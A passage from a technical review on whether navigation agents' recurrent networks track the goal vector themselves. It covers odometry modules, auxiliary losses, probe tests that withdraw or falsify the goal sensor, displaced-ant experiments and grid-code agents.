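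The final module's average error per step was 1.1 cm sideways, 0.9 cm forwards and 0.0065 radians (0.37°) in heading. By the formula above, forty forward steps with heading errors of that size would put the agent about 0.24 m off course if the errors were random, and 1.3 m if they were all in the same direction. The first figure is within the challenge's success distance, but the second is far outside it.

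Zhao and colleagues trained their policy with exact position readings, then replaced those readings with the odometry module's estimates. The agent succeeded in 69.8% of the challenge's test episodes without further training. Fine-tuning the policy on the estimates raised the success rate only to 71.7%, with an SPL of 0.525. The policy could evidently use an estimated vector in almost the same way as the exact one.

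*Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* largely closed the gap by scaling up the same approach. It enlarged the odometry network, gave it the agent's action as an input, and increased the training set from 500,000 to 5 million image pairs. It also averaged several estimates of each movement, made from the original images, mirror images and, for turns, images in reverse order, after converting the results back to the original frame. If the network's estimates always err slightly to the left, the mirrored estimates err to the right after conversion, so averaging should remove the constant bias that does the most harm over a long path.

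The policy and its weights stayed the same throughout these comparisons. It succeeded in 64.0% of validation episodes with the weakest odometry module, 96.0% with the best one, and 99.8% with exact position readings. All of the improvement in tracking therefore came from outside the policy. The best module's SPL was 0.77, close to the 0.80 with exact readings. Even a planner with a full map reached about 0.84, because noisy movements push an agent off the shortest path.

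The module was less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings. In Matterport3D buildings, which were not used in its training, success fell to 79.4%, while the same policy with exact readings reached 94.4%. On a real LoCoBot, the agent succeeded in one of nine attempts, although it covered 92% of the distance on average. It seemed to have the most trouble stopping close enough to the goal, where the accumulated error matters most.

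Errors in the supplied vector help researchers test whether a policy computes its own estimate of the goal's position. Suppose the module has drifted and places the goal 0.5 m to the left of its true position. A policy that only relays its input will encode the wrong position. If a probe can recover the true position from the policy more accurately than the whole history of supplied vectors allows, the policy has added information, perhaps by using the camera to correct the drift. This comparison is impossible with an exact sensor because the supplied and true positions are the same.

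### Training the recurrent state to hold position

The other remedy is to train the recurrent network to track the goal. Grande, Batra and Wijmans (2021), in *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck*, trained an LSTM with the navigation reward and extra objectives called auxiliary losses. The network's inputs are the current depth image, the change from the previous image, the fixed goal and the previous action.

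Small output networks read the agent's position $\hat p_t$ and heading $\hat h_t$ from the LSTM's output. During training, the simulator supplies the true values $p_t$ and $h_t$, and the errors adjust the LSTM:

$$L_{\text{position}} = \sum_t \lVert \hat p_t - p_t \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{heading}} = \sum_t \text{angle}(\hat h_t, h_t)$$

Two similar losses train the features extracted from consecutive images to predict the agent's latest movement. The true position is needed only during training, so the trained agent navigates without it.

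Code outside the LSTM still computes the goal vector from the predicted position and heading, then passes it to the layers that choose the action. Grande and colleagues found that the agent did not learn to stop reliably without this computation. Because the goal vector enters after the LSTM, the LSTM can't be relaying it in its output at that time step.

Grande and colleagues also gave the agent limited access to the true goal vector during training. The vector passes through an information bottleneck, a noisy channel, and the agent loses reward in proportion to the information that gets through. This is meant to let the agent first learn to navigate with help and then learn to track its position. During testing, random noise replaces the channel's contents.

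They compared the two additions after 120 million steps, with reliable movements and a noise-free camera:

| Training | Success | SPL | SoftSPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 11.5% | 0.110 | 0.683 |
| Bottleneck only | 15.2% | 0.142 | 0.700 |
| Auxiliary losses only | 63.1% | 0.583 | 0.772 |
| Both | 67.2% | 0.597 | 0.741 |

Almost all of the gain in success comes from the auxiliary losses. SoftSPL changes much less, so the agents without these losses also got most of the way to the goal. They were not accurate enough to stop in the right place.

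With longer training and a larger reward for stopping near the centre of the target area, the agent reached 75.1% success and an SPL of 0.689. Grande and colleagues compare this with Datta and colleagues' agent, which has an odometry module and reached 53.5% and 0.508. But Grande and colleagues count a stop within 0.36 m as a success, while the earlier figures are based on a limit of 0.2 m. Some of the apparent advantage must come from the wider target, which has more than three times the area.

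The Habitat challenge gives a fairer comparison, because its entrants faced the same noise and the same success distance:

| Agent | What tracks the movement | Test success | Test SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Odometry module | 15.7% | 0.119 |
| Grande and colleagues | LSTM with auxiliary losses | 16.3% | 0.122 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Odometry module | 71.7% | 0.525 |
| *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* | Odometry module | 94% | 0.74 |

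The last result is from the 2021 challenge and the others are from 2020. By these figures, the LSTM did about as well as the first odometry module and much worse than the later ones. The gap may be due more to training than to where the tracking takes place. An odometry module can learn from a fixed set of labelled image pairs, but the LSTM has to learn tracking and navigation together. As its navigation improves, it reaches new places where its tracking is less accurate.

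A probe would easily find position in this LSTM because the auxiliary losses train the network to make it readable, just as Bono and colleagues trained their robot agent to output its goal vector. The result shows that an LSTM can learn path integration from images, but not that it would do so from a navigation reward alone.

Training a network to predict the goal vector doesn't guarantee that it will navigate well. Datta and colleagues trained the hidden state to predict it with an auxiliary loss, but didn't give the prediction to the policy as an input. Success rose only from 9.9% to 19.2%. Either the predictions were inaccurate or the policy used them poorly, and the success rates alone don't show which.

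### Whether an ordinary LSTM can rotate its memories

An agent without a position sensor has to update its remembered goal vector whenever it moves. When the agent turns, it has to rotate the vector, which means multiplying the remembered coordinates by the sine and cosine of the turn, taken from the current input. A standard LSTM mainly adds its input to its memory. Its gates multiply, but each gate scales a single stored number by a factor between 0 and 1, whereas a rotation combines two coordinates. An LSTM can approximate the products with its nonlinear units, but its design doesn't make this easy.

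Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated robot moves at random and receives landmark coordinates in its current frame, a yes-or-no label for each landmark, and its exact movement since the last step. At the end, the network must recall the labels and give every landmark's position relative to the robot's final position and heading.

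The LSTM, a GRU and two newer designs, S4 and Mamba, all recalled the labels perfectly. All four had trouble with the coordinates, particularly those of landmarks from early in the sequence, and S4 and Mamba did worse than the LSTM. The networks received the exact movement at every step, so the errors came from applying that movement to the remembered coordinates, not from poor egomotion estimates.

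Yang and colleagues then added a multiplication to the LSTM. The standard design computes new memory content as $\tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$. Their Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Unit, or SRU, computes

$$\tanh\big(s_t \odot (W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)\big), \qquad s_t = W_s x_t + b_s$$

so a list of factors $s_t$ that depends on the current input scales the mixture of input and memory. With this change, the errors stayed low for early and late landmarks alike.

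An ordinary LSTM may still be able to track a goal. The test requires memory of many landmarks and arbitrary movements, whereas a point-goal agent has one goal to track. In Habitat's noise-free setting, the agent's turns are also all the same size, so it can learn a fixed transformation for each action. Alternatively, it can keep a running estimate of its own position in the starting frame, as Grande and colleagues trained their LSTM to do, so that it doesn't have to rotate the goal at every step.

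The navigation results for the SRU are even less informative about goal tracking. Yang and colleagues trained robots to cross mazes, stairs and fields of pillars or pits. Robots with an LSTM succeeded in 63.5% of episodes and those with the best SRU in 78.9%. But at every step, the network receives the goal's current position in the robot's frame, along with the robot's linear and angular velocity. On the real robot, a separate laser-based localisation system provides these values. Because the goal vector is supplied, the SRU's advantage must come from something other than tracking the goal.

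The SRU's advantage probably comes from remembering obstacles and routes. In one maze, the LSTM robot kept going back and forth in a dead end, while the SRU robot found its way out. The advantage also depended on a training technique in which two policies train side by side and learn from each other. Without it, the gap shrank to 61.8% against 65.7%.

### Navigation without a position sensor in 2026

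Many current systems still supply the goal vector. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) trains a policy for real-world robots that receives a noisy distance and direction to the goal at every step, much as a point-goal agent does in simulation. *Memory Over Maps* (2026) uses a ready-made DD-PPO policy to reach objects and resets its recurrent memory whenever the goal changes. The policy can still navigate after a reset because its next input includes the distance and bearing to the new goal, whereas a policy that relied on memory to track its goal would lose track of its position.

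In other systems, the trained network does the tracking. *LoGoPlanner* tracks the goal using camera images, while *GUIDE* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses sensors in the joints and body of a four-legged robot. The robot receives the goal's position only once, at the start. The sensors report how it is moving up to 200 times a second, and a GRU combines these readings over time. From the GRU's output, three small networks predict the robot's velocity, the current goal vector and the position of the starting point relative to the robot. In training, the simulator corrects all three predictions. The policy receives the predictions as inputs, together with features from a depth camera.

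In simulated mazes and cluttered spaces, the robot reached the goal in 99.6% to 99.9% of trials. Its goal vector was off by 0.21 to 0.31 m on average over an episode. A trial counted as a success if the robot got within 0.2 m of the goal, which seems easier than Habitat's rule that the agent must also choose to stop there. In real-world tests, the robot stopped once it estimated that the goal was less than 0.2 m away, and the true remaining distance averaged about 0.2 to 0.3 m. Its longest route in these tests was 56.1 m.

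Wang and colleagues also replaced the predictions with the summed step-by-step movement estimates of an odometry network, Legolas. Legolas estimated velocity more accurately, with an error of 0.07 m/s compared with 0.11 to 0.12 m/s, but its goal vector was worse, with an average error of 0.40 to 0.51 m. A small but consistent bias could explain this, because it accumulates while larger random errors partly cancel. The predictor in *GUIDE* trains on the goal vector, so training penalises accumulated error directly. It also trains together with the policy, whereas Legolas was ready-made, which may account for some of the difference.

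Another comparison shows how much the robot depends on the explicit goal prediction. Without it, success fell from 99.6% to 70.9% in the hardest mazes, but only from 99.9% to 96.7% in the harder of the two cluttered settings. The robot still had its prediction of where the starting point was. If $s_t$ is the starting point's position in the robot's frame, the goal vector is

$$v_t = s_t + R(-\theta_t)\,g$$

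so the robot needed only its heading $\theta_t$ and the original goal $g$ to recover the rest. In the running example, $s_t$ is (−0.87, 0.50) and the rotated goal is (4.96, 0.60), which add up to (4.10, 1.10) after rounding. The network may have learned to do this sum without ever being trained on its result, but it may also have steered by something simpler. Wang and colleagues did not probe the hidden state of this version for the goal vector.

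## Tests that remove or falsify the input during an episode

While an agent's sensor is exact, an experimenter can't use a probe to distinguish the supplied goal vector from one that the network computes itself. To do so, the experimenter has to let the agent learn where the goal is and then remove the sensor or falsify its readings.

### Withdrawing the sensor

The experimenter fits a probe on recorded ordinary episodes to predict the goal vector from the agent's hidden states, then freezes the probe's weights. In a new episode, the experimenter gives the agent a correct sensor reading, turns off the sensor, and applies the probe to the hidden states that follow.

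In the running example, the agent receives (4, 3), loses its sensor, takes four forward steps and makes three left turns. If the network only relays its input, the probe returns whatever value has replaced the reading. If the network holds its last reading, the probe returns (4, 3). If the network updates the vector, the probe returns about (4.10, 1.10). The last two vectors are 1.9 m apart, so even a probe with an error of half a metre could usually distinguish them.

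A network may also do a bit of each. Over many recordings, a regression can estimate the mixture:

$$\hat v_t \approx a\,r_t + b\,v_s + c\,v_t$$

The regression fits the decoded vector $\hat v_t$ as a weighted sum of the replacement value $r_t$, the last true reading $v_s$ and the true current vector $v_t$, with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ respectively. An agent that only relays its input has $a = 1$, one that only holds the last true reading has $b = 1$, and one that only updates its own estimate correctly has $c = 1$, with the other two weights at zero in each case. Just after the true input is withdrawn, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are almost the same, so the regression needs long gaps with plenty of turns to distinguish holding from updating.

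The error also develops differently over time in each case. If the agent relays the input, the error appears at once, or within a few steps if the network's gates are partly open. If the agent holds the last reading, the error depends on how far it has moved and turned since then. If it updates that reading, the error starts near zero and accumulates slowly, like the odometry errors of agents that never had a position sensor.

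A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. In ordinary episodes, the hidden state contains a clean copy of the sensor reading, and the probe learns to use that copy. If other units hold a rougher estimate that the network computes itself, the probe can fit its training data without them. After the withdrawal, the probe would then return the replacement value even though the estimate is still there.

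It also helps if the experimenter chooses the actions, for instance by replaying a recorded route. All networks then make the same movements, and an agent that would have stopped when its sensor failed stays in the test.

### What replaces the reading

When a test removes a reading, the network still receives some number in its place and processes it as a reading. A distance of zero means that the agent is at the goal, so zero is not a neutral replacement, and an agent that chooses its own actions may stop.

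An experimenter can zero the goal input in two ways in an agent like DD-PPO, which receives the distance to the goal and the cosine and sine of its bearing. Setting the distance and bearing to zero before computing the cosine and sine gives the network (0, 1, 0), which places the goal at the agent's own position. Setting all three numbers to zero afterwards gives it (0, 0, 0), which no real bearing can produce, because the squares of a cosine and a sine always add to 1.

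Zeros cause a different problem when the goal, position and heading are separate inputs. To the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues, zeros mean that they are still at the starting point, facing the way they faced at first. A network that subtracts and rotates correctly, but has no memory at all, then gives

$$R(0^\circ)\,\big((4,3) - (0,0)\big) = (4, 3)$$

Zeros lead to the same answer, (4, 3), as holding the first reading. Turning the sensor off later easily distinguishes the two. Suppose the agent takes its four forward steps with the sensor on, so its last true goal vector is (3, 3). The sensor then goes off, and the agent makes three left turns and takes another forward step. Zeros still lead to (4, 3), holding the last reading gives (3, 3), and updating it for the agent's movement gives (3.85, 1.10).

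The blind agents detect collisions from an unchanged position, so constant readings can also look like collisions. If the position reading is stuck at zero, every forward action appears to have hit a wall, and the network may respond to walls that aren't there.

| What replaces the reading | What a network without memory gives in the example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero distance and bearing | (0, 0) | Means "at the goal" |
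| Zero position and heading | (4, 3) | Looks the same as holding the first reading |
| Random noise | The latest noise value | Can overwrite the memory |
| The last reading, frozen | (4, 3) | Looks the same as holding |
| A learned "missing" signal | No particular vector | The agent must have trained with it |

Dwivedi and colleagues used noise in iSEE. Noise is useful because the experimenter knows every false value and can check whether the decoded vector follows those values from step to step. If it does, the network is relaying them. A frozen reading disturbs the network much less because it is a plausible value, but it can only show whether the network updates the vector. If the decoded vector stays the same, the network could be relaying the frozen reading or holding a vector it stored earlier.

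A "missing" signal is a separate input that marks a reading as invalid, so the network can learn to ignore it. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) uses one for the depth cameras of a flying robot. When a camera fails midway through an episode, its readings disappear and a mask marks the affected part of the view as missing. With one randomly chosen camera disabled, the robot succeeded in 74% of simulated episodes if it had started with two cameras, 85% with three and 92% with four. In one real flight, the robot stopped moving forward after the failure, turned about 180° to point a working camera at its target, and carried on.

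For a goal sensor, it is probably best to repeat the test with two very different replacement readings, such as "5 m to the left" and "5 m to the right". If the decoded vector changes with the replacement, it is at least partly relayed from the sensor. If it stays the same and matches the true vector, the information must come from elsewhere.

### Training with and without gaps

An agent trained without missing readings may fail when one is removed, for reasons unrelated to what it has learned about the goal. *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration* (Vijayabaskaran and Cheng, 2026) shows that this problem can be serious. Its simulated agent looks for an unmarked goal in a fixed place, using camera images and a supplied vector that contains the distance and direction to the goal and the agent's heading. One version always had both inputs during training, while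 another lost one of them in 10 of every 30 trials.

The agent trained with gaps in its inputs navigated almost perfectly with either input alone. The agent trained with both inputs always present succeeded in about 56% of test trials with only the images and 39% with only the vector, even though the exact goal vector is enough to solve this task. A drop in success after an input is removed therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the information it needs.

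Training with gaps avoids this problem but changes what the experiment measures, because the agent is now rewarded for coping without the sensor. Success shows that such a network can learn to keep track of its goal, but provides little evidence about an agent trained with the sensor always on. The effect of such training can be large. In *SLA* (2026), a study of robot arms, hiding the arm's own joint readings in 25% of training samples raised average success from 38.1% to 79.2%, while hiding them in every sample gave 56.7%. The network had apparently used the joint readings as a shortcut instead of making full use of its cameras.

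The length of the gaps matters too. If the sensor fails for single steps at random, an agent can hold the last reading and lose very little, because the next reading corrects it. After a gap of 40 steps, the held reading may be off by 10 m. *MEMBOT* (2025) observes that few studies focus on sensor dropout, and that most work on robustness doesn't model failures that last for several steps.

*Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) tests long failures by switching off a simulated robot's cameras 0, 2, 4 or 6 seconds into an episode of at most 12 seconds, while leaving its laser distance sensor on. Varying the start of the failure would also be useful for a goal sensor, because a failure at 0 seconds would measure what the agent can do with no information about the goal, and later failures would show what it has retained. The paper's two standard image networks were trained with sensor dropout, but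 its network wired like an animal brain and its network with a "small-world" layout were not, so differences between the two pairs could come from the wiring or from the training.

None of these 2025 and 2026 studies turns off a point-goal agent's goal sensor partway through an episode and then decodes the goal vector. The dropout studies remove cameras or joint readings and mostly measure task success.

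### Other ways to get the right answer

If the probe returns something close to (4.10, 1.10) after the withdrawal, the network may have updated the vector, but several simpler explanations could also account for the result.

An agent that usually walks towards its goal gets closer at a fairly steady rate, so the number of elapsed steps predicts the remaining distance. In the running example, a network that stored "5 m" and subtracted 0.25 m for every forward step would estimate 4 m after four steps. The true distance is 4.24 m, and many probes couldn't detect the difference.

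The control is a baseline probe that receives the first reading and the step count. If a probe of the hidden state does no better than this baseline, there is no sign of path integration. Routes with detours make the comparison much stronger, as do routes on which the agent turns back and forth in place for a while. Another option is to make the step length random. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026), simulated agents have to stop at an unmarked reward zone on a track, and each "go" action moves them by a random amount. They can sense their speed, but counting actions doesn't tell them exactly how far they have come.

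In *GUIDE*, Wang and colleagues give a four-legged robot its goal only once but include the time since the start of the episode among its inputs, so the robot might use elapsed time to estimate how far it has travelled. Another of their experiments suggests that elapsed time alone is not enough to keep track of the goal. A version trained without the 200 Hz stream of joint and motion readings still received the same kinds of readings, including elapsed time, ten times a second, but it lost track of both the goal and the starting point and almost never reached its target. However, this version also spent much of its time stuck in dead ends, where elapsed time is a particularly bad guide to distance.

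A probe could also calculate the current goal vector from recent actions, even if the agent does not. Most point-goal agents receive their previous action as an input, and even a random recurrent network retains traces of the last few. The probe could combine those traces with what remains of the last goal reading. Researchers can control for this by running an untrained network through the same actions and input removal, and by making the gap long enough for the traces to fade. With half-open gates, about one millionth of an input remains after 20 steps.

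The probe may also compute the goal vector itself. If the experimenter refits it on episodes with the sensor off, it can learn to do this from an old reading and a record of movements that the network stored but never combined. A probe that receives several consecutive hidden states, or the agent's actions, can do this more easily. To guard against this, the experimenter can keep the original probe or limit the new one to a linear function of a single hidden state. If the probe needs the actions as an input, the experimenter can give a copy the same actions but a hidden state from another episode, to measure how well it computes the goal vector without the matching hidden state.

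Finally, another sensor may reveal where the goal is. In Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's arena the goal never moves, so the agent can learn which views lead to it. Their network is feedforward and can't store earlier readings of the vector, so when it finds the goal without the vector, it must be navigating by sight. *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation* (2026) reports something similar for a robot that normally receives a planned path and depth images, and can navigate by either one when the other is removed. A withdrawal test should therefore use new buildings and a new, unmarked goal in each episode.

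### A target that disappears

The closest thing to a full withdrawal test comes from neuroscience. Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024), in *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, trained networks on a task they had previously used with macaques. A target appears 1 to 4 m away on an open plain and vanishes after 0.3 seconds. The animal or agent has to steer to where the target was and stop within 0.65 m. The ground shows only short-lived patches of texture, which reveal movement but can't serve as landmarks.

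The artificial agents receive the target's position for the first 0.3 seconds, or about three time steps. After that they have only their last command and noisy readings of their forward speed and turning rate. An efficient agent needs around two seconds to reach the farthest targets, so it makes most of that journey without seeing the target. The only training signal is a reward for stopping in the right place, so the agents are not explicitly trained to hold a position in memory.

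All the agents learned to stop close to the target, and linear decoders recovered the task's variables from their networks. This is good evidence that reward alone can teach a recurrent network to track a goal it can no longer sense. But the task is much easier than point-goal navigation because it has no walls, takes a few seconds, and lets agents stop more than three times as far from the target as Habitat does. The target also vanished in every training trial, so the agents had as much practice as possible with a missing goal reading.

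Zhang and colleagues then changed the task in ways that ruled out some of the shortcuts. In one test, the same joystick command moved the agent faster or slower than before, so neither elapsed time nor a count of commands gave the right distance. In another, random pushes moved the agent off course. Agents with separate networks for estimating the situation and choosing actions still had accurate internal estimates and controlled their movements well. Agents with less specialised networks did worse on the new tests, even though they had mastered the original task. Some of them had presumably learned to rely on how far a command usually moved them, which accurate stopping in the training task would not have revealed.

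Researchers can also observe a monkey's estimate without a decoder, from its gaze. *Coding of latent variables in sensory, parietal, and frontal cortices* describes how, in the macaque version of the task, the animals' eyes stay on the target while it is visible. After it disappears, their gaze continues along the correct path but gradually drifts away from it, much as a path integrator's error would grow.

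### False readings

The converse test leaves the sensor on but makes it report a false vector. The regression from the withdrawal test still works if $r_t$ now stands for the false reading. In the example, if the agent is where the true vector is (4.10, 1.10), the sensor might report (4.10, 2.10). A network that only relays the reading gives (4.10, 2.10). A network that also computes its own accurate estimate, and weights the sensor by one quarter and that estimate by three quarters, gives (4.10, 1.35).

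A gated network that only relays its input can produce a similar compromise, because it blends new inputs with old ones. But a relay leaves the old reading unchanged as it fades, while a network that does path integration updates it as the agent moves and turns. The false reading should therefore last for several steps and include some turns, so that this distinction appears in the regression as a difference between $b$ and $c$.

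Networks do learn such compromises when their sensors give them a reason to. Zhang and colleagues found that their best agent combined two sources of information about its state, a prediction from its last command and its noisy observation, and gave more weight to whichever was more reliable. For two independent estimates with error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the best weight on the second is

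$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$$

If the second source is an exact sensor, $\sigma_2^2$ is zero and the weight is 1. So we should expect an agent trained with a perfect GPS+Compass to follow a false reading completely, even if it could have kept track of the goal by itself.

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng rotated the vector supplied to an agent that had trained with gaps. Some units in the agent's network are active only in certain parts of the arena, like place cells in a rat's brain. When the vector was the only input, the centres of these active regions rotated by almost exactly the same angle as the vector, as expected if the network simply relayed it. When the camera was also on, many of the centres rotated much less, some didn't move at all, and the agent found the goal more often. The correction came from sight, because a feedforward network keeps no earlier estimate that it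 could use instead.

A robot can also tolerate false position readings because its task doesn't require accurate ones. *ERA* (2026) tests a system that searches buildings for objects. In the harshest test, the system's position reading was off by an average of 0.96 m and its heading by 11.4° at the end of an episode, yet it kept 95% of its original success rate. The system can recognise the object with its camera, so its success does not show that it corrected the false position. The same result would be remarkable in a point-goal agent, which has to stop within 0.2 m of a pair of coordinates.

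In agents like *GUIDE*, an experimenter can falsify the computed vector directly, because the network passes it to the policy as a separate set of numbers. Wang and colleagues replaced the robot's predictions of the goal and starting point with the true values. In the hardest mazes, the average episode shortened from 22.1 to 20.7 seconds, and collisions fell from 4.8% to 3.6% of episodes. Inserting a wrong vector would be more informative, because if the robot then walked to the wrong place, we would know that it steers by this prediction.

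### Displaced ants

Biologists have used unannounced displacement to study path integration for decades. The model animal is *Cataglyphis*, a genus of desert ants that forage far from their nests and return in a nearly straight line. While an ant walks, it updates a home vector, the distance and direction back to the nest. The ant gets direction mainly from the sky, and distance from its steps and the visual flow of the ground.

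If an experimenter carries an ant somewhere else, the ant takes no steps, so its stored home vector doesn't change. If the ant navigates by landmarks or smell, it should head for the real nest. If it navigates by the stored vector, it should walk the distance and direction that would have taken it home from where it was picked up, and miss the nest.

*Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which Markus Knaden and Rüdiger Wehner carried ants of the species *Cataglyphis fortis* from a feeding site directly to the entrance of their own nest. Although the ants had the nest's smell, its surroundings and their nestmates in front of them, they ran away from the nest, in the direction that would have led them home from the food. The home vector returns to zero only once an ant is inside the nest.

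An ant that runs off in a straight line might just be fleeing, so the experiment needs a comparison group. *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing*, a study of a different species, provides one. It compared ants caught at the feeder, before they started home, with ants caught just before they entered the nest, when their home vector was close to zero. Both groups were handled the same way and released in the same unfamiliar place, so they differed only in their stored vector.

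The equivalent test for a point-goal agent is simple to run in a simulator. When the agent in the example reaches (1, 0) with a heading of 30°, the experimenter switches off its sensor and moves it back to its starting point without changing its heading. The true goal vector is now (4.96, 0.60). An agent that does path integration still has (4.10, 1.10), and in an open room it will stop at (3, 3), 1 m from the goal. An agent that has just arrived at its goal can serve as the zero-vector control, and it should stay where it is after the same displacement.

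The sensor must either be off or register the displacement. If it kept reporting positions as though the agent had not been moved, an agent that only relays the sensor's reading would also give (4.10, 1.10). A camera also complicates the test, because a sudden change in the image may reveal the jump. Blind agents are therefore the easiest to test. Ant researchers take similar precautions. In the field study *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, which puts the home vector in conflict with the smell of the nest, the researchers flattened the nest hills a day in advance to remove visible cues.

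*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) includes an early counterpart with artificial agents, which explore a maze, find a goal and then reappear elsewhere. A decoder that predicts their position from the hidden state becomes uncertain after each jump and recovers as new images arrive. The agents evidently work out their position at least partly from what they see, since a pure path integrator would have kept a confident but wrong estimate.

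Voegeli and colleagues trained ants to visit two feeders through narrow channels, one 4.5 m and the other 5.7 m from the nest, 45° apart. They then removed the food at the first feeder and opened a new channel from it that led past the location of the second. No ant had ever walked between the feeders, but subtracting one stored vector from the other gives the 4.1 m displacement between them. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first U-turn on the side of the second feeder. Ants that knew only the first feeder searched equally on both sides.

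Inside a channel, an ant sees only a strip of sky, which distorts its compass by an amount that depends on the time of day. Voegeli and colleagues used earlier measurements of this distortion to calculate where each ant should expect the second feeder. The predicted distances ranged from 2.3 to 5.7 m. The ants' searches peaked closer to these predicted places than to the true one. This is hard to explain unless the ants computed the displacement from their own distorted headings. An experimenter could run the same test on a navigation agent by adding a constant error to its compass and checking whether the decoded goal vector is wrong by the amount the formula predicts.

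### Real robots

Experiments on physical robots have not yet included these tests. In *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021) ran a LoCoBot through a total of 21 test episodes in a French castle and a modern office building. The robot's network received depth and colour images and, at every step, the distance and direction to the goal from a separate localisation system.

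Grad-CAM shows which sensor mattered when by calculating how strongly a small change in each input would affect the score of the chosen action. By this measure, the goal reading had roughly the same importance throughout the episode. The depth image became important when boxes blocked the way or the robot had to find a turning, but mattered much less when the same boxes stood to one side. At the end, the robot ignored its camera because the supplied distance was enough to decide when to stop.

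We would expect this flat curve from an agent that steers by a supplied vector throughout the episode, but a robot with its own backup estimate could also have produced it. Grad-CAM measures the effect of a tiny change in a reading that is still there, so it can't show what the robot would have done without the reading.

Janny and colleagues came closer with a study of 262 episodes on a real robot. NAVER LABS Europe's *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation* explains that the laboratory's robots drive at about 0.7 m/s and choose their next speed while still moving, so the network has to anticipate where the robot will be when a command takes effect. The robot's inputs include a fixed goal, wheel measurements and a map-based position estimate. The network also has an output layer trained to predict the current goal vector.

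Janny and colleagues tested whether the network had learned how the robot moves. They trained a probe to take the hidden state from one moment of a recorded drive and forecast the robot's position and heading over the next 20 steps. This is about six seconds, in which the robot covers about 4 m at full speed. The forecast was open-loop, meaning that the probe received no later sensor readings, but the robot had all its sensors on throughout the drive.

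They conclude that the agent has learned realistic dynamics and that its memory contains "somewhat precise" plans over a limited horizon. One version of the probe also received the robot's subsequent actions. Its forecasts are weaker evidence about the network, because a probe with access to the robot's speed and next commands can calculate the path itself. The version without the actions has to decode the robot's planned route from the hidden state, so its accuracy depends on the plan as well as on what the network has learned about motion.

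The evidence for the role of sensing is more indirect. Janny and colleagues added noise to the wheel measurements, found that the agent was sensitive to it, and inferred that sensing corrects the internal forecast. This sensitivity shows that the network uses the measurements, but measuring the correction directly would require cutting off the readings during a drive, letting the estimate drift, and then restoring the readings.

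The forecasts therefore test whether the network represents the robot's own motion, not whether it updates the goal vector. Updating requires that motion information, but the network must also apply it to the remembered goal. This robot would be well suited to the missing test of updating because its output layer already gives the goal vector at every step, so experimenters wouldn't need to fit a new probe. They could switch off the wheel measurements and the position estimate for six seconds, leave the camera on, and compare that output with the true vector as the robot drives.

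## Agents that are never given a displacement to the goal

Even an agent without a position sensor receives the goal's starting coordinates, which give the agent's displacement to the goal at the first step. Three other systems never receive a displacement. One explores until it finds the goal and stores a code for that place, another learns a maze through repeated attempts, and the third receives the names of two street intersections.

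If an agent is never given its displacement to the goal, a decoder that finds the goal's distance or direction in its network can't be reading a direct copy of an input. But the network may not have computed that distance or direction either. The agent's location alone often predicts where the goal lies, and the decoder may be comparing separate codes for the agent's and the goal's locations that the network never compared.

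### A stored code for the goal's location

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to find goals in a simulated 2.5 m square arena and in mazes with several rooms. The goal stays in one place throughout each 5,400-step episode. Each time the agent reaches the goal, it earns 10 points and reappears somewhere else, so it scores well if it can go straight back to the goal.

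The agent has two recurrent networks with different inputs. The grid network receives the agent's velocity along two axes and the sine and cosine of its turning rate, with noise on the velocities. At about 5% of steps it also receives an estimate of position and heading from the camera. The policy network, which chooses the actions, receives:

- the condensed camera image
- the latest reward and the previous action
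- the current grid code, which is the grid network's activity at that moment
- the goal grid code, which is a copy of that activity from the agent's last arrival at the goal, or zeros before the first arrival

The grid network learns path integration from correct answers supplied by the simulator, not from reward. These answers are encoded as the activity of artificial "place units", each active around one spot, and "head direction units", each active around one heading. After 15 seconds of movement in the arena, the trained network's average position error was 12 cm, compared with 88 cm for an untrained network. Software outside both networks saves the goal grid code and repeats it at every step, so the policy network doesn't have to remember the goal, but it does have to compare the goal code with the code for its current location.

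The names come from grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at any point of a regular triangular lattice. One cell's firing can't show which point of the lattice the animal is at, but lattices with different spacings can together identify a position. The displacement between two positions can then be calculated from remainders. In a corridor with one lattice that repeats every 3 m and another every 4 m, an agent at 2 m has the remainders 2 and 2, and a goal at 7 m has the remainders 1 and 3. Going from the agent's remainders to the goal's takes 2 steps forward round the first cycle and 1 round the second. The only whole number from 0 to 11 with remainders 2 and 1 is 5, which is the displacement in metres.

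Banino and colleagues proposed that grid codes let the policy network compute a vector to the goal in this way. Their experiments test whether the network compares the two codes, but not whether it uses this arithmetic.

### Distance and direction in the policy network

To look for the result of the comparison in the policy network, Banino and colleagues recorded the network's activity in 200 episodes. They waited until the agent had reached the goal once and been moved to a random location, allowed it eight steps to work out where it was, and sampled the activity four times over the next twelve steps. A linear decoder, fitted to later parts of the episodes, predicted the straight-line distance and direction to the goal from these samples. The decoder could not have relied on elapsed time, because the number of steps since a random relocation gives almost no information about the distance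 to the goal.

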